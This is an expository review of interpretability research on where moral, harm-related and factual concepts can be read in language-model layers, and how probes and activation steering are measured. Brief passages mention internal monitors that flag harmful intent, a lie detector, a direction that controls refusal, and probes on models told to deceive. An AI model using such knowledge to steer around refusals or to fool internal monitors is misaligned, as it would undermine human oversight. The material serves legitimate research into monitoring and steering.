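# Where moral and harm-related concepts sit in the layers of language models, and what this means for steering

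## Layers, probes and steering: what it means to say where a concept sits

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of processing steps called layers. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Small models have around 16 layers and large ones several dozen. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, can record the numbers at any layer and test whether a concept such as harm, fairness or betrayal is already present there.

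Knowing where a concept sits helps in choosing which layer to monitor or steer. A monitor reads a model's internal state at some layer to flag harmful intent, and steering edits the internal state at some layer while the model runs to change its behaviour. But a statement like "this model represents fairness at layer 14" is shorthand for a measurement, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from the fact that different measurements on the same model can pick out different layers.

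### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each layer a transformer holds one vector per token, a few thousand numbers long, and the running series of these vectors from layer to layer is the residual stream. Every layer has two components. The attention module moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream instead of replacing what was there. With h(ℓ) for a token's vector after layer ℓ, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in a form equivalent to this, leaving out a rescaling step:

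a = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = a + MLP(a)

By the recursion, h(ℓ) is the token's input embedding (its starting vector) plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have written. Information from an early layer therefore stays in the sum until a later component cancels it. Later layers also receive anything an experimenter adds at layer 5, just as if layer 5 had written it.

The same layer number can mark different relative positions in different models. Layer 8 is halfway through OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers, but a quarter of the way through OLMo-3 7B, a related model with 32. Researchers therefore compare relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers and runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Layers near the input are called "early" and those near the output "late". This convention assumes that small and large models carry out similar processing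 at similar relative depths, which may not be true.

### Probes, concept vectors and the steering rule

The commonest instrument for finding a concept is the linear probe. A researcher collects sentences with and without the concept, runs them through the model, saves the vectors at layer ℓ and fits a classifier:

p = sigmoid(w·h(ℓ) + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight per coordinate, w·h(ℓ) is the weighted sum, b shifts the threshold, and p is the estimated probability that the sentence carries the concept. Fitting changes w and b but leaves the language model frozen. The researcher tests the probe on sentences that were not used to fit it, then repeats the process with a new probe at each layer to get a curve of accuracy against depth. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, for example, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted such probes at every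 layer of OLMo-2 1B, using 240 pairs of sentences like "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Random guessing on such a task gives an accuracy of 0.5.

A concept vector needs no fitting at all. It is a difference of two averages, one over a set A of texts with the concept and one over a set B without it:

v = (average of h(ℓ) over A) − (average of h(ℓ) over B)

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built their vectors this way for 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* and rescaled each vector to length 1. The choice of B matters as much as the choice of A, because two vectors that could both be called "care" may capture different distinctions. Suppose A contains scenarios about cruelty. If B contains breaches of etiquette, v captures whatever separates moral wrongs from merely odd behaviour, but if B contains cheating and disloyalty, v captures what is particular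 to cruelty.

A probe's weights w and a concept vector v are directions in the same space, and researchers steer with either, but they can differ. Suppose two groups of sentences differ on average by 2 units on one coordinate, where the standard deviation within each group is 4, and by 1 unit on a second coordinate, where it is only 0.5. The concept vector is the difference between the averages, (2, 1), which is mostly the first coordinate. The best linear classifier also takes the scatter into account. For bell-shaped clusters with independent coordinates, it weights each coordinate by its difference divided by its variance, which gives (2/16, 1/0.25) = (0.125, 4), almost entirely the second coordinate.

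To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the vector away from the concept. The model finishes its computation on the altered vector, and the researcher compares the model's answers with those from an unaltered run.

The value of α means little on its own, because the residual stream grows with depth. In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a typical (root-mean-square) entry of about 0.13 in the early layers and about 1.0 in the late ones. An added vector with a typical entry of 0.1 is therefore about 77% of the size of the residual stream in the early layers and about 10% in the late ones. To compare layers, we need the relative steering strength, which is the size of the added vector divided by the typical size of the residual stream at that layer. Without that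 correction, an early layer can look easy to steer only because the added vector was larger relative to the residual stream there.

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

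### One concept, four layers

After running every measurement at every layer, a researcher still has to decide which number counts as the concept's location. The invented figures below are for a ten-layer model. Separation is the gap between the two groups of sentences along the concept vector, in standard deviations. The last column shows the percentage-point rise in answers that favour the concept when the researcher steers at that layer with a fixed relative strength.

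| Layer | Probe accuracy | Separation | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 1 |

The probe first scores above 0.6 at layer 2 (relative depth 0.2). Accuracy peaks at layer 6 (0.6), separation is widest at layer 8 (0.8), and steering works best at layer 5 (0.5). Two teams using the same model and sentences could therefore correctly report different locations for the concept, one early and one late.

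Each measure can also mislead in its own way. The onset layer, where a probe first beats chance, depends on the threshold. Reblitz-Richardson sets it at 60% accuracy, which a probe can reach by luck when the test set is small. Random guessing on 16 sentences gets at least 10 right 23% of the time. When Reblitz-Richardson probed six moral categories separately, with 16 test sentences each, the best layer of the untrained network already scored between 62.5% and 75%.

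The layer of highest accuracy is hard to identify reliably when several layers score almost the same. Between layers 6 and 9 of the invented table, accuracy varies by two points, which is two sentences in a test set of a hundred. In OLMo-3 7B, many layers score close to 1.0 by the middle of training, and Reblitz-Richardson warns that the highest-scoring layer changes with the probe's random seed, so "mid-network" is about as precise as one should be.

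Separation keeps growing after accuracy reaches its ceiling because it measures how far apart the groups are, while accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary each sentence falls. Yu and colleagues use a standardised Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance one group's scores must shift to match the other's, divided by their pooled standard deviation. Separation is measured along one chosen vector, so a concept that spreads over several directions can score poorly even when a probe finds it.

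Steering is the only one of the four that involves the model's output. Its result depends on how strongly the researcher steers, which tokens they steer and which behaviour they score.

### Readable does not mean used

A probe accuracy of 0.95 shows that the vector contains information about the concept in an accessible form, but it does not show that the model relies on that information. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, the researcher fits the probe after the model has finished training, and for a different task. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so it may well contain information that no later layer uses.

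The experiments in Belinkov's review point both ways. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) took a probe for subject–verb agreement and used it to nudge a model's internal states towards the right answer. The model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement, so in that case the probe had found something the model used. Elazar and colleagues (2021) went in the opposite direction and deleted properties such as part of speech. Their method fits a probe, subtracts the part of each vector that lies along the probe's direction,

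h̃ = h − ((h·w)/‖w‖²) w

and repeats until little trace of the property is left. Properties that probes read very well did not necessarily hurt the model's word predictions when they vanished. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) built datasets in which a property took the same value throughout, so that it was useless for the model's own task, and found that probes could pick it up regardless.

Deletion results can also be ambiguous, because a behaviour may survive if the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. They are cautious about steering too. Successful steering is good evidence that a direction can influence the output, but weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses that direction, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that normal text never activates.

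### Reading words instead of meaning

A probe may also give the right answer without detecting the concept it is meant to find. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" a verb because it has learned to pair that word with that label, regardless of the word's role in the sentence. Similarly, a probe that tells "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" may have learned little more than a list of unpleasant words.

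Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account, to give each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at that task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

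A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. Memorisation could therefore account for nearly all of the flexible probe's success, which is a good argument for keeping probes linear.

When Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers, probes on the first were more accurate (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on a word's identity because it is easier to recover close to the input. Ranking layers by raw accuracy can therefore partly reflect how well each layer preserves word identity.

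Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected that a control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, although English uses it as both, and that the ideal way to solve such a task is pure memorisation. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. This is a serious limit for studying moral concepts, because an action's moral status usually depends on the sentence around it.

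For sentences, a simpler safeguard is the lexical floor. The researcher trains a classifier on the same sentences but gives it only word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, instead of the model's internal vectors. The probe has to beat this classifier's score to provide evidence that the model represents more than vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson reports a floor of 0.86 for pairs that swap one loaded word and 0.63 for pairs in which the context decides. A probe accuracy of 0.90 would be weak evidence for the first kind of pair but much stronger evidence for the second. Because the floor is one number for a whole dataset, it cannot show, as selectivity can, whether one layer's score owes more to vocabulary than another's.

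### The token position

A sentence of twelve tokens has twelve vectors at every layer, and the researcher must pick one or combine them. In the models studied here, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today", one of Reblitz-Richardson's sentences, the vector at "lied" cannot reflect the motive at any layer, because the motive comes later.

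Yu and colleagues read the last token, which has access to the whole text, while Reblitz-Richardson averages over all positions. In the lowest layers, these choices give different results for a reason unrelated to morality. Before the first layer, each vector is only the embedding of its own token. The average of those embeddings is effectively an unordered list of the sentence's words, so a probe can already detect "betrayed" in it. If every sentence ends in a full stop, the last token's embedding is the same for all of them, and no probe can beat chance there until attention has brought in information from earlier tokens. Averaging therefore tends to give an earlier onset than last-token reading. In higher layers, averaging can dilute the moral signal if it is concentrated at one or two positions.

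In chat models, a researcher can also choose whether to read the model's activations at the last word of the request or at one of the fixed markers after it, which show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Arditi and colleagues (2024) searched over layers and these closing positions together to find a direction that controls refusal, and kept the combination that worked best. A layer chosen this way is the best for one position, and a different layer might work better at another.

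A probe can score well by detecting a hidden state's position in the text instead of the concept being studied. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could have predicted success fairly well from position alone. As a control, the paper trained new probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 original probes at the layers under study outscored their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Studies of moral concepts that compare positions would benefit from the same check.

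### Moral foundations and sparse features

Researchers looking for moral concepts in a model need a list of them, and many take it from Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty, and a recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Care and fairness form an "individualizing" cluster, while loyalty, authority and sanctity form a "binding" cluster that concerns the group. Part of the theory's appeal is that it comes with short scenarios, questionnaires and hand-labelled social media posts that can serve as training data. The opposing theory of dyadic morality holds that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm. If so, the separate foundations should also converge on a single direction inside a model.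 Yu and colleagues place the human evidence between these two views, because studies often find several dimensions but the dimensions correlate. Reblitz-Richardson uses the six-part list only to balance a set of sentences and does not claim that models organise morality that way.

A foundation is a broad thing, and one direction for care may mix several narrower ones, bodily injury and grief for example. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for separating them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on one layer's vectors to rewrite each vector as a sum,

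h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + constant

The directions d come from a learned dictionary, which for middle layers commonly contains four to eight times as many directions as the layer has coordinates. Training penalises the strengths f so that only a few are nonzero for any given token. Each direction is a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They can then measure the angles between a layer's features and a concept vector. The layer whose features align best with the vector is another candidate for the concept's location. But Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder up to 10–50% of the features may rarely or never activate, and that many extracted features may have no causal role.

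Researchers can use these tools to test whether moral concepts become readable in later layers than factual ones, and whether the best layer for reading a concept predicts where to steer. One might expect moral concepts to appear later if judging wrongdoing depends on understanding who did what to whom. If the best layer for reading does predict where to steer, researchers would save a lot of work. One pass over the sentences yields the vectors for every layer, whereas a steering sweep has to rerun the model for each layer and strength and then score the outputs. Barez and colleagues say that locating a concept before steering is already standard practice, but warn that even causal evidence for its location does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

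## The factual comparison: at what depth truth and factual knowledge can be read

Whether moral concepts count as late depends on what they are compared with, which is usually factual truth. Since 2023 researchers have trained many probes to distinguish true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in Japan". A probe can't do this from a single word, because "Japan" also ends plenty of true sentences, so it needs some information about whether the city and country match. Factual recall is a different task, in which the model itself has to produce "France" after "The city of Paris is in".

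### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and inventions. They ran the sentences through two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and trained a small neural network to tell true from false using the vectors from one layer at a time. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. In OPT, average accuracy was 65% at layer 16, 71% at layer 20 and 64% at the last layer. In LLaMA2, it fell steadily from 83% at layer 16 to 71% at the last layer. Layer 16 was the earliest they tried, so accuracy in LLaMA2 may well peak at an earlier layer. The same network scored only 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, which suggests that wording alone explains little of the result.

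The best layer changed when the text changed. On 245 statements that OPT generated, layer 28 did best and layer 16 did worst, and Azaria and Mitchell could not explain the shift. The ranking is uncertain with so few statements, but it was an early sign that the best layer depends on the dataset as well as the model.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, fitted a linear probe to every attention head in LLaMA-7B instead of to the residual stream. The heads in each layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. The team used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Probes on many heads did no better than chance. The best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy, and most of the information appeared in early to middle layers. Because the stream carries forward the outputs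 of earlier layers, truth could still be readable from the stream in late layers after it has faded from the heads' outputs.

Li and colleagues then steered the model through the heads with the highest probe accuracy. They applied the usual steering rule to the output x of each of these heads, with one extra factor, σ:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is a direction that points from false towards true answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. Scaling by σ means that a single value of α shifts every head in proportion to its normal variation. In Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, the method raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method used the readings to choose where to steer, but its success does not show that the best heads for reading were also the best for steering.

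In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose which layer to study by its causal effect on the model's answer. They gave LLaMA-2 models a few labelled statements followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied one vector at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

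In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of vectors had a strong effect: those at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Marks and Tegmark thought the group at the end of the statement probably represented the statement's truth. Their probes read the vector at the full stop in layer 15 of 40 (relative depth 0.375), the latest layer in that group.

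They also checked whether the probes were only detecting likely text. For negated city statements, truth had a correlation of −0.63 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, because the model gives a high probability to "France" even after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracked probability would do badly on such sentences.

Their steering test shows how much the choice of direction matters. They added a truth direction to the vectors in the second group and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones. In the 13B model, with directions derived from statements about cities and their negations, the difference between averages scored 0.85 and the weights of a logistic-regression probe scored 0.33, even though the two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well.

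### Simple facts early, counting and arithmetic late

Marks and Tegmark noticed that true and false statements separated in later layers when they had a more complex structure, such as two claims joined by "and". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested this directly by varying how many steps it takes to check a statement. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and always read the activations at the final full stop.

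For simple statements about cities, a probe separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4, a relative depth of about 0.13. Truth became readable much later for arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52" and for statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. But when the list had only two cities, the probe succeeded early, presumably because the model can compare two facts without counting. All these probes test for truth in the same model at the same position, so the difference in depth comes from the work needed to establish whether a statement is true.

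Probes' early-layer success on simple facts also did not extend to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on simple statements to negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10, the probes almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. At this depth the probes seem to detect whether the city and country go together, which matches the truth of a simple statement but is the opposite of the truth of a negated one.

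They found that at layer 7, about 38% of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that flips under negation and about 10% along one that does not. At layer 12 the shares were equal, at about 33% each, and by the middle layers the direction unaffected by negation dominated. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated statements were opposite at first, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

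Researchers often look for truth at layer 12. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that reached 94% accuracy on clear-cut statements at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) chose layer 12, counting from zero, for Llama-3.1-8B because the gap between true and false statements was largest there relative to the scatter within each group. Poulis's results suggest that both studies read the model halfway through a transition. The layer that best separates true from false statements may not be the one where the truth direction generalises best.

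Other recent results mostly point to the middle layers, although they do not all measure the same thing. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset it tested. In *DePass* (2025), accuracy on TruthfulQA and on CounterFact, a set of true and altered factual statements, rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle-to-late layers. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports peaks around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B, both close to half depth. But those probes predicted whether the model was about to answer "True" or "False", even when instructed to deceive, so the peaks show where the model's upcoming answer can best be read rather than the truth of the statement.

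Naming a single layer may be the wrong way to summarise such results. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model's answer would be truthful before the model generated it. Averaging the probe scores from all layers gave the best result in 23 of 24 model-benchmark pairs, which suggests that useful evidence is spread across the network.

There is also some doubt about what truth probes detect at any depth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that they rely on a statement's superficial resemblance to familiar text. The paper chose the layer where its non-linear probe worked best on the original statements and used the same layer for the reworded ones, so part of any drop in accuracy could come from that layer being less suitable for the reworded text.

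The factual baseline is therefore a range of depths. Simple matches between a city and a country are readable in the first fifth of the network, a signal that survives negation appears around the middle, and the results of counting or arithmetic appear later still. A moral concept that peaked at half depth would come later than the city-country matches, at about the same depth as the signal that survives negation, and earlier than the results of counting or arithmetic.

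### Facts and values in the same model

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, offer the most detailed numbers for factual and value-laden concepts in the same models. They proposed that simple concepts become readable in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers, and tested this with linear probes on nine datasets and nine models. Three datasets concern facts. Among the four that they class as emotional is HateEval, a collection of tweets with labels for hate speech. These are the accuracies for LLaMA-13B, which has 40 layers:

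| Relative depth | City facts | CounterFact | CommonClaim | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.481 | 0.486 | 0.741 | 0.719 |
| 0.25 | 0.985 | 0.763 | 0.733 | 0.832 |
| 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.839 |
| 0.67 | 0.993 | 0.776 | 0.751 | 0.838 |
| 0.83 | 0.990 | 0.768 | 0.741 | 0.832 |
| Last layer | 0.990 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.835 |

Which concept comes first depends on the accuracy threshold. Jin and colleagues use 0.7 as their threshold for effective comprehension. Hate speech passes it at the first layer, where accuracy on city facts is still at chance. With a threshold of 0.9, city facts would come first, passing it by a quarter of the way through the network, and hate speech would never pass it.

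Vocabulary probably explains much of the early-layer score for hate speech, because a single slur can identify a tweet as hateful. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in their city statements in the same proportions as the true ones, so a classifier that only counts words should do little better than chance. The low peak score for hate speech may have a separate cause, since people often disagree about which tweets qualify and no probe can reliably predict inconsistent labels.

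The column for CommonClaim, a set of general-knowledge statements, is misleading. At the first layer, the probe gave nearly every statement the same label, and its accuracy was 0.741 because about three quarters of the statements had that label. Jin and colleagues interpret this accuracy as early understanding, but they also report an F1 score of only 0.034 at that layer. F1 falls towards zero when a probe almost never identifies the class it is meant to detect. By half depth, F1 had risen to 0.515, while accuracy had barely changed.

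Their measure of onset, the "jumping point", is the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. This measure has a similar weakness, because a dataset that starts at an accuracy of 0.50 can jump by gaining 5 percentage points, while one that starts at 0.72 has to gain more than 7. A concept that is already readable at the first layer can therefore appear to emerge late or not at all.

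Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, which published 360 snapshots of it from different points in training. At every layer of every snapshot they fitted linear probes for five properties, always at the last token:

- truthfulness, from TruthfulQA
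- toxicity, from ToxiGen, whose hostile statements about minority groups are implicit
- awareness of privacy
- fairness, measured by whether a statement expresses a stereotype
- robustness, measured by whether someone has randomly changed the case of some letters

Layers 12 and 18, at relative depths of about 0.4 and 0.6, gave the highest accuracy for all five, so there was no sign that toxicity and fairness become readable later than truth. However, the main plots include only every sixth layer, so a gap of three or four layers might not be visible.

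The letter-case test happens to serve as a control. Detecting stray capitals doesn't require understanding the sentence, yet this property was also easiest to read in the middle layers. The shared peak may therefore reflect something about the middle layers, or about reading the last token, and be weak evidence of how abstract each concept is.

For each layer, accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed sequence for a one-layer toy model, which first memorised individual facts and only much later linearly separated true statements from false ones. A model can evidently store facts before it has a truth signal that a linear probe can read.

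Qian and colleagues also steered the chat version of the model with vectors from its training snapshots, and vectors from snapshots with higher probe accuracy tended to steer better. But they chose the steering layer by searching over layers and strengths, and the correlation is across snapshots rather than layers, so it does not show whether the layer where probes are most accurate is also the best layer to steer.

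*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) covers truth, honesty, morality and harmfulness. Its method places a text in a template such as "Consider the amount of … in the following", reads the vector at the last token, and takes differences between pairs of texts. The "reading vector" is the direction along which these differences vary most. For honesty, Zou and colleagues collected vectors throughout the model's reply, and their lie detector sums the scores over the middle 20 layers, where reading was strongest. They report a single accuracy of 85.0% for morality, on short descriptions of right and wrong behaviour, and over 90% for harmful requests, in a different model. These figures do not allow a layer-by-layer comparison of truth and morality.

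Zou and colleagues read utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for the person in it, at two positions in their template. The vector at the word "happiness" worked well in the middle layers, while the vector at the last token worked well in both the middle and later layers. A study that read facts at one of these positions and values at the other could therefore find a difference in depth caused entirely by the positions.

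### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would change the concept and hold everything else fixed, including the model and the probe. The probe matters because a more flexible or better-fitted one can find a weak signal several layers earlier. Jin's and Qian's studies hold both fixed, but Zou's does not hold the model fixed.

Comparing depths requires the same token position and prompt. Qian reads the last token throughout. Jin does not specify the position in the method section, and the prompts differ in layout. The instruction comes before the statement in the factual sets but after the tweet in the hate-speech set. If the probe reads the end of the prompt, the model first has to carry information about the tweet across the whole instruction. Wording also matters. Poulis and colleagues found that just asking the model to judge correctness changed the truth directions considerably.

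The datasets being compared should have the same size and balance of labels. In Jin's most important pair, one dataset has 1,496 city statements and the other has 6,000 tweets. CommonClaim shows that label imbalance can also affect results. The two datasets need similar lexical floors as well, but none of the three studies reports one.

Finally, the two sets should be about equally hard. Jin and colleagues measured difficulty by putting the questions directly to three chat models, whose average accuracy was 92% for city facts, 76% for hate speech and 71% for CounterFact. Hate speech and CounterFact are close enough to compare. In LLaMA-13B, probe accuracy on hate speech levels off by a quarter of the way through the layers, while accuracy on CounterFact rises another five points by the halfway mark. In this best-matched pair, the value-laden concept becomes readable slightly earlier than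 the factual one, though offensive vocabulary may account for that.

None of the three studies meets all of these conditions. Whether language models make values readable later than facts is still an open question.

### How a difference in difficulty can look like a difference in depth

Suppose that a ten-layer model builds up truth and wrongness on exactly the same schedule. Both signals reach 40% of their full strength at layer 3 and 100% at layer 6. The factual set is easy, and at full strength the true and false statements lie 5 standard deviations apart. The moral set contains many borderline cases, so its two groups end up only 2 standard deviations apart. For two bell-shaped groups of equal size and spread, the best possible accuracy is

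accuracy = Φ(separation / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This gives:

| Layer | Share of full separation | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on moral cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 6–10 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.84 |

A researcher who sets the threshold at 0.8 will report that facts become readable at layer 3 and moral concepts at layer 6, or relative depths of 0.3 and 0.6. The model handles both at the same pace by construction, so the gap doesn't show that moral understanding builds on factual understanding, even though it looks like strong evidence for that. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 shrinks the gap to one layer. If the researcher had chosen difficult arithmetic for the factual set and sentences full of loaded words for the moral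 one, the order would have reversed.

Expressing each accuracy as a share of its own maximum gain over chance helps only a little. At layer 3, the factual set has reached 69% of its maximum gain and the moral set 46%. Removing this difference requires converting accuracy back into separation, which gives 40% for both sets. That conversion is unreliable when accuracy approaches 1, as it does for city facts, or when inconsistent labels limit it.

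Building the data so that the factual and moral judgments are equally difficult would be safer. One sentence could test both, as in "Paris is in France, and Anna returned the wallet she found there". Swapping "France" for "Japan" makes the first half false, and swapping "returned" for "stole" makes the second half morally wrong. Each sentence then has two labels, so both probes use the same text, token position and number of examples. The word "stole" would still reveal the moral label by itself, so the moral half would need cases where the label depends only on context. The facts would also need to be obscure enough that the model made about as many mistakes on them as on the moral cases when asked directly.

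## OLMo: moral words are readable at the first layer, moral meaning in the middle

Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on OLMo use moral sentences of roughly this kind, where the label depends mainly on context. OLMo is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also publishes checkpoints, or copies of a model saved during training. The main results come from the finished OLMo-2 1B and 37 of its early checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps from step 0 (before training) to step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson numbers the model's 16 layers from 0 to 15.

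### Loaded words and mild words

The experiments use two sets of sentences. The first is the 240 word-swap pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated candidate pairs from handwritten examples. Automatic filters then removed duplicates, pairs of very different lengths, and neutral sentences with moral content. In an earlier version, some neutral sentences had moral content, and the results for liberty were unstable until Reblitz-Richardson removed those sentences.

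The 200 context pairs mostly keep the action the same and change milder words around it. There are 50 pairs of each type:

| What changes | Example | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 0.64 |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry / wealthy stranger | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister safe / hurt | 0.61 |
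| Roles | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner | 0.57 |

The two sentences in a context pair share at least 60% of their content words and differ in length by at most two words. Neither may contain any of 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder" or "stole". This removes the most obvious vocabulary, but some difference in tone remains. The words "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are hardly neutral, and the judge example changes one adjective instead of reversing who does what to whom.

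### The order in which probes succeed

Reblitz-Richardson fitted probes to the average of each sentence's token vectors, at every layer of every checkpoint. For comparison, the study also used sentence pairs that differ only in having a positive or negative adjective, and pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The table gives the training step at which accuracy first passes 0.70, the level at which it settles, and the lexical floor.

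| Property | First readable at step | Accuracy at plateau | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words (word-swap pairs) | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Moral context (context pairs) | 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The model may appear to learn about morality before grammar only because it first picks up whatever is easiest to tell from vocabulary. The order of the steps exactly matches the order of the lexical floors, and for moral words and sentiment, a classifier using only word counts already passes the 0.70 threshold. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the timing alone can't separate moral understanding from vocabulary, and describes the result at step 1,000 as moralised words becoming separable from neutral ones.

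The gap between moral context and syntax is also uncertain. The 5,000-step figure for moral context is an average over four random splits of the data, which ranged from 4,000 to 7,000, and Reblitz-Richardson reports no such range for syntax. Both plateau at 0.77, which could reflect a limit of the 1B model or of the method, since averaging the token vectors discards much of the information about word order.

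A different measurement gives nearly the opposite order. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that models give to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "I love books." and "I love book." In Pythia, another family of models with public checkpoints, a preference for the correct forms began to grow by about 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. To track meaning, they measured how closely a word's vector resembled its vector in the final checkpoint. That resemblance began to rise only after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. OLMo-3 7B showed the same order.

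These findings are compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's. A probe can separate "betrayed" from "greeted" long before the words' vectors stop changing, and a model can assign "books" a higher probability than "book" before a probe on averaged vectors can detect a scrambled sentence. So "moral words before syntax" describes what these probes can detect and shouldn't be taken as a general order of learning.

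### Testing on an unseen type of sentence

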